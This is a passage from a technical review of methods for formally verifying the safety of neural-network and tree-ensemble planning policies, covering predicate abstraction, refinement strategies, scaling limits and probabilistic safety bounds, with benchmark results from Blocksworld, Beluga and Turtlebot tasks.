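Schubert and Höller's symbolic search stores whole sets of states in binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs for yes-or-no functions, instead of using predicates. It begins with all start states at once and repeatedly computes every state the policy can reach in one more step, until it finds an unsafe state or no new states. The variant in the table computes the policy's choices only for the states it has just reached. This variant settled 27 of the 30 tree ensembles, compared with 26 for PPA, and was usually much faster on the larger tasks. Predicate abstraction is therefore no longer the leading method for tree ensembles. The result does not carry over directly to neural networks, because symbolic search uses the trees' threshold tests to build its diagrams.

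The comparison with nuXmv also differs for tree policies. Jain and colleagues found that PPA did better in Blocksworld and, for the most part, in Transport. In the other integer tasks, PPA and nuXmv performed about equally without the filter, and some nuXmv algorithms were faster with it. Predicate abstraction in nuXmv still ran out of memory everywhere.

### An aircraft-parts warehouse and a robot

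Jain and colleagues also added two tasks that are closer to real applications. One of them, Beluga, is an abstract version of a logistics problem at Airbus. Parts arrive on a transport plane in one order, but the factory may request them in another, so some have to wait on racks. The start condition allows any order of arrival, and the model leaves open which part the factory requests next. A state is unsafe if all the racks are full, which reflects a practical guideline to keep one free for unexpected deliveries. In Schubert and Höller's runs, PPA proved each of the six Beluga tree ensembles safe in under half a minute.

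The other task concerns Turtlebot 3, a small research robot that can turn left, turn right or move forward, and measures its distance to obstacles with laser sensors. Amir and colleagues had trained neural policies for it and checked single decisions, testing whether the policy ever moves forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Jain and colleagues checked whether the robot can ever drive into an obstacle that is K steps away at the start. Because the sensor readings are real numbers, this was the first use of PPA on an infinite state space. The proof that the loop always ends does not cover this case, since it assumes a finite state space.

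PPA proved one of the neural policies safe in about the same time regardless of K, because it found the same small reason for safety each time. For another policy, which was unsafe, the running time grew with K. The tree ensembles that imitated the unsafe policy were safe because they turned at the last step, whereas the unsafe policy drove on. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training.

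These verdicts apply to a simplified model of the robot. The real sensor readings change in a non-linear way that the tool cannot express, so the model allows a range of possible readings after each action. The range includes every reading that can really occur, so a proof of safety also holds in the original environment. A violation can depend on readings that never occur there, so it may not carry over.

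### Limits on networks, models and scale

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) lists four limits of the 2022 method: it needs access to the network's weights, it needs a formal model of the task, a person has to supply the predicates, and most of its optimizations work only for ReLU networks. The refinement loop removed the need for hand-chosen predicates, as the review notes.

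The tool still needs the policy's internals and a formal model. Someone has to write every guard and update in linear arithmetic, and the proof is only as reliable as that description. The Turtlebot example shows that a cautious approximation can sometimes replace an exact model, but writing it required people who knew the robot's sensors.

The work on tree ensembles extended the approach beyond ReLU networks. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues named graph neural networks, which can process inputs of varying size, as a major step still to come. Among neural networks, their implementation handles only feed-forward ones, and the largest in the 2023 and 2024 experiments had 128 hidden neurons in total.

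Scale is the more serious restriction. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applied PPA to neural policies for 26 tasks, including Blocksworld, Beluga and trucks on icy roads. Some tasks have more than 10^44 states. With 24 hours and 16 GB per policy, the tool proved four policies safe and one unsafe, and timed out on the other 21.

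Putrich and colleagues then trained formula networks to imitate the neural policies. The hidden neurons of a formula network compute "and" or "or" over true-or-false inputs, so each one represents a logical rule. With formula networks trained to reproduce the original policies' scores, the tool settled 16 of the 26 tasks, four of them as safe. In one case the time for a proof of safety fell from 22,528 seconds to 43. However, these networks reached the goal in only 57 per cent of runs on average, compared with 83 per cent for the original policies. Formula networks trained to reproduce only the original policies' choice of action reached it in 82 per cent, but with them the tool settled just 12 tasks and proved only one safe.

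Putrich and colleagues found unsafe runs by sampling for 18 of the 21 neural policies that caused timeouts. For the other three, neither sampling nor 24 hours of verification gave an answer. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) had already shown how to make such sampling more effective in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. When an action has several possible outcomes, their program favours those that look closest to the unsafety condition. This found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes uniformly at random. Running a test of this kind first would avoid many futile attempts to prove unsafe policies safe, although sampling cannot show that a policy is safe.

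## Later ways of choosing predicates

Witness splitting separates the reached state from the witness on every variable where the two differ, including any that the policy ignores. Suppose the policy picks an action when x ≥ 5 and ignores y. If the witness is (x = 8, y = 3) and the concrete path has reached (x = 2, y = 7), witness splitting adds the predicates x ≥ 8 and y ≤ 3. The predicate x ≥ 8 roughly approximates the decision boundary, but y ≤ 3 is unrelated to it and can still split abstract states throughout the state space.

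In their 2023 workshop paper on predicate selection, Vinzent and colleagues, joined by Min Wu and Haoze Wu of Stanford University, tried to keep only the variables that matter to the policy's decision. They borrowed the idea from research on explaining image classifiers.

### Finding the relevant variables

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) looked for the pixels responsible for a network's classification of an image. Their procedure visits the pixels one at a time and builds a set of irrelevant ones. At each pixel, a solver checks whether the classification can change if this pixel and all those already in the set vary by up to some bound ε, while the rest of the image stays fixed. If it cannot, the pixel joins the set; otherwise, it becomes part of the explanation. In an example with nine features, the explanation consists of features 4, 5 and 8. As long as these three keep their values,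 no change of up to ε in the other six can alter the result.

For witness splitting, the state variables replace the pixels and the witness replaces the image. Only the region between the witness and the reached state matters, so each variable may move only towards its value in the reached state. The bound ε is the largest fraction of that distance a variable may cover. With ε = 0.5, x can fall from 8 to 5 and y can rise from 3 to 5.

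In the example, y is irrelevant at every bound because the policy does not use it. Whether x is relevant depends on the bound. At ε = 0.5, x goes no lower than 5, and the policy still picks the action. The policy first stops picking it at x = 4, which is four of the six steps from 8 to 2, so x becomes relevant at ε = 2/3.

The order in which the tool checks variables can affect which ones it finds relevant. Suppose a different policy picks the action when x + y ≥ 4, the witness is (4, 4) and the reached state is (0, 0). At ε = 0.75, each variable can fall to 1. Lowering one leaves a sum of 5, but lowering both leaves 2, which is below the threshold. The tool therefore labels whichever variable it checks first irrelevant and the other relevant, although the policy treats them alike. Finding the smallest possible set of relevant variables would take far too much computation, so the tool uses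 a rule of thumb from Wu and colleagues. It sets each variable to its lowest and then its highest value, measures how much the network's outputs differ between the two, and checks the least sensitive variables first. This tends to leave few relevant variables.

In VeriX the user chooses the bound ε. That would not work well in the refinement loop, where every refinement brings a new pair of states. If the bound is too small, no variable is relevant and the tool has nothing to split on. If it is too large, the tool also selects variables that matter only far from the witness. Vinzent and colleagues therefore use binary search to find the smallest bound at which any variable is relevant. In the example, the search tests 0.5 (nothing relevant), 0.75 (x), 0.625 (nothing), 0.6875 (x) and 0.65625 (nothing). It then stops because the last two values, which lie on either side of the exact bound of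 two thirds, are less than 0.05 apart. At this precision the search always takes five runs of the adapted procedure, each with at most one solver query per variable. The added time was negligible compared with the time spent on transition queries.

### Where to split

After discarding y, the tool still has to choose a threshold for x. Vinzent and colleagues tried three split points:

- At the witness, as in the original method, the predicate is x ≥ 8. The policy certainly picks the action in the witness, but the states with x = 5, 6 or 7 end up on the wrong side.
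- Midway between the two states, it is x ≥ 5. In this example that happens to be the exact decision boundary, but nothing guarantees it.
- At the perturbation bound, it is x ≥ 4, because 8 − ⅔ · 6 = 4. This overshoots by one. The bound marks the first value at which the decision changes, and the predicate leaves that value on the witness's side.

The loop ends with any of these splits, but an inaccurate one can make further refinements necessary.

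### An inconclusive test

The group tested seven configurations on 18 of its Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies. Two used all differing variables, one splitting at the witness and the other midway. Three used the variables selected by VeriX, with one configuration for each split point. The sixth used only the most sensitive variable and split midway, and the seventh chose variables and split points at random. The group ran each configuration with ten random seeds because the search order and the witnesses the solvers return depend partly on chance.

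Of the 18 policies, 16 were settled by at least one configuration. A VeriX configuration had the lowest average time on 7 of these, the old method of selecting all variables on 5, selecting the most sensitive variable on 3, and selecting at random on 1. The table gives average times in seconds for four policies on which the configurations differed widely. A run that timed out counts as 24 hours, twice the time limit.

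| Configuration | 8 blocks, cost-ignoring, 16 neurons | 4 blocks, cost-aware, 32 neurons | 6 blocks, cost-aware, 32 neurons | 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring, 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables, at witness | 13,000 | 1,400 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| All variables, midway | 14,000 | 2,000 | 23,000 | 33,000 |
| VeriX, at witness | 4,200 | 10,000 | 8,200 | 19,000 |
| VeriX, midway | 23,000 | 630 | 6,300 | 33,000 |
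| VeriX, at bound | 13,000 | 890 | 4,100 | 43,000 |
| Most sensitive variable, midway | 13,000 | 810 | 6,000 | 42,000 |
| Random | 40,000 | 3,700 | 16,000 | 17,000 |

VeriX with a split at the witness was the fastest configuration in the first column and the slowest in the second. Some of the seven VeriX wins also mean very little. In one, the times were 38 and 39 seconds. In another, on the cost-ignoring policy with eight blocks and 32 neurons per layer, the averages of about 80,000 seconds imply that nine of the ten runs timed out even with the winning configuration.

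Running times also vary between seeds, so a single one is weak evidence that one method is faster than another. The original loop's earlier proof for the cost-aware policy with four blocks and 64 neurons per layer took 25,082 seconds. That proof is still valid, but over ten seeds the same method averaged 69,000 seconds, which is possible only if at least six of the runs timed out.

VeriX did reduce the number of predicates that each refinement of the policy's decisions added. On the cost-ignoring policy with eight blocks and 16 neurons per layer, these refinements added an average of 11 predicates per run instead of 27. But the loop needed 10 such refinements instead of 6, and the total number of rounds rose from 36 to 52. The total number of predicates stayed at 62, because refinements for ordinary spuriousness now added 51 predicates instead of 35. The pattern was similar elsewhere. This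 suggests that many of the predicates VeriX avoided were useful, because the policy may ignore a variable that the abstraction still needs in order to track where the blocks are.

Vinzent and colleagues call the results "highly inconclusive". For each configuration, the standard deviation was of the same order of magnitude as the average on at least half of the 16 policies. On nine policies, the average times of all seven configurations, including random choice, were of the same order of magnitude. The group takes this as a sign that the benchmarks are too small to show whether choosing variables carefully helps. The evidence on split points is a little clearer. With all variables, splitting at the witness beat splitting midway on 11 policies. Among the VeriX configurations, splitting at the witness was best on 8 policies, compared with 4 for the midway split and 3 for the split at the bound.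 The witness, the cautious threshold, seems to be the more reliable choice, even though it is the furthest from the boundary in the example.

### Bounding the probability of an unsafe state

In a 2026 paper, Marcel Vinzent, Holger Hermanns and Jörg Hoffmann changed refinement again to answer a different question, whether the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state can exceed a given limit. Calling a policy unsafe because of one very unlikely outcome is too strict for many applications, where a small risk may be unavoidable. The limit applies to the probability from the worst start state. If the model also contains choices without probabilities, the tool uses their worst possible outcomes.

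Vinzent and colleagues had little earlier work to build on. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) also computes upper bounds on the probability of failure, but only within a fixed number of steps, and for policies that choose their actions at random in a deterministic environment. Vinzent and colleagues consider deterministic policies in a random environment, with executions of any length, so the two methods cannot be compared directly.

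The abstraction changes little. An operator now has several updates, each with a probability, so an abstract transition leads to a distribution over abstract states. The transition query checks whether there is one concrete state in which the policy picks the action and every outcome leads to the required abstract state. Since operators have few outcomes, the query takes only slightly longer than before. The tool then computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe abstract state. The true probability can't be higher, so if the result is within the limit, the policy is safe in the new sense.

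### Counterexamples that consist of many paths

If the result exceeds the limit, the tool must check whether the violation is real, and one path is usually no longer enough to show that. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and each unsafe path has a probability of 0.3, it takes two paths to show a violation. Both must begin in the same concrete start state, because the limit applies to each start state separately.

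Suppose the only start states are x = 2 and x = 6, and they share an abstract state. One unsafe path with probability 0.3 is possible only from x = 2, and another with probability 0.3 only from x = 6. In the abstraction, these probabilities add up to 0.6, which counts as a violation. Both paths are real, but the true probability of an unsafe path is 0.3 from either start state, so the counterexample is spurious.

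Vinzent and colleagues handled such cases by extending a method that Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang developed in *Probabilistic CEGAR* for probabilistic systems without a neural policy. The tool collects unsafe abstract paths in order of decreasing probability and uses Z3 to check that each is possible if the policy is ignored. Once their total probability exceeds the limit, Z3 looks for the start state that permits the most probable combination of them. If that combination's probability does not exceed the limit, the tool checks whether the probability still unaccounted for could make up the difference. If it could, the tool collects more paths; otherwise, the counterexample is spurious.

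The tool uses the network only when a combination exceeds the limit. It first checks whether the policy can follow each path in the combination, and then whether it can follow all of them from the same start state. If the policy can't follow one of the paths, the tool refines the abstraction much as the original loop does, with weakest preconditions or witness splitting. If the policy can follow every path, but not all from the same start state, the tool uses a new method called start witness splitting.

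Start witness splitting collects start states that permit different paths. For each variable v, it sorts the values that occur in these states and adds the predicate v ≤ c for every value c except the largest. In the example, this gives x ≤ 2, which puts the two start states into different abstract states, so the sum of 0.6 no longer arises. With a third start state at x = 4, the tool would add x ≤ 2 and x ≤ 4. Like ordinary witness splitting, the method uses every variable on which the states differ, even if it is irrelevant to the danger.

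The check with the network can miss a real violation, because it examines only one of the most probable combinations and another might have revealed the violation. An exact check would need an optimizing solver that can handle neural networks, which few can. As in the original loop, a missed violation delays the answer but cannot make it wrong.

### Closing in from both sides

If a user doesn't know which limit to check, the tool can instead narrow down the probability itself, starting with the interval from 0 to 1. Each abstraction gives an upper bound, which falls as refinement removes spurious paths. Each confirmed set of paths gives a lower bound, since the policy can follow all of them from one start state. By default, the tool starts with a limit of 0, raising it by 0.05 when it confirms a violation and lowering it by 0.05 when the abstraction proves the limit safe. It keeps all its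 predicates between steps and stops when the bounds are at most 0.05 apart. If time runs out first, the current interval is still valid.

Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 instances, each a policy with or without applicability filtering. They had changed the tasks so that chance affects safety: blocks can drop onto the table, tiles can slip into unsafe positions, and an overloaded truck can lose a package. The results therefore do not contradict the earlier safety proofs for the same domains. The tool finished on 16 instances within 12 hours. The table shows the Blocksworld policies tested both with and without filtering, with running times in seconds.

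| Policy | Interval without filter | Time | Interval with filter | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring, 16 neurons | 0.37–0.41 | 18 | 0.41–0.65 | unfinished |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring, 32 neurons | 0.25–0.27 | 33 | 0.19–1 | unfinished |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware, 16 neurons | 0.34–0.36 | 44 | 0.34–0.42 | unfinished |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware, 32 neurons | 0.27–0.28 | 1,145 | 0.17–0.44 | unfinished |
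| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring, 16 neurons | 0.95–1 | 79 | 0.95–1 | 321 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware, 32 neurons | 0.95–1 | 4,121 | 0.95–1 | 38,289 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring, 16 neurons | 0.95–1 | 454 | 0.95–1 | 3,396 |

The count of 16 finished runs somewhat overstates the method's success. In ten of them, the lower bound reached at least 0.95 and the upper bound stayed at 1. The tool had shown that these policies are almost certain to fail from some start state, which is useful but doesn't require proving that anything is safe. Only the other six produced an upper bound well below 1. The lowest was 0.19, for the cost-ignoring policy with four blocks and 64 neurons per layer. Five of the unfinished runs still narrowed the interval to a width of less than 0.3. All four Transport runs stopped with an interval of 0.1–1.

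Applicability filtering made verification much harder. The tool failed to finish on 9 of 13 instances with the filter, compared with 7 of 19 without it. Vinzent and Hoffmann had already found that the filter complicates the transition queries. Here it also tends to produce huge numbers of improbable paths, perhaps because a filtered policy keeps moving where an unfiltered one would get stuck. In an earlier workshop version of the paper by Vinzent and colleagues, the largest set of paths for the first policy in the table grew from 75 to 74,220 with the filter, and analysing counterexamples took up nearly all of the 12 hours. The largest set in any run had 420,997 paths, for an unfiltered policy with six blocks.

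Searching for the interval often took little longer than checking one limit directly, and in one case it succeeded where the direct check failed. For the filtered cost-aware policy with four blocks and 32 neurons per layer, the tool could not prove a limit of 0.5 within 12 hours when it started from that limit, but it proved it in 2,056 seconds when it worked up from 0.

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET. Like nuXmv, these tools were not designed for neural policies. None of them accepts one as input, so the group encoded each network as an additional component of the model. For three of the tools, it also had to round the values inside the network, which can change the policy's decisions. Only one run with the five tools finished, across all settings. In that run, Storm took 180 seconds on the unfiltered cost-ignoring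 policy with six blocks and 16 neurons per layer, while the group's own tool took less than 80.
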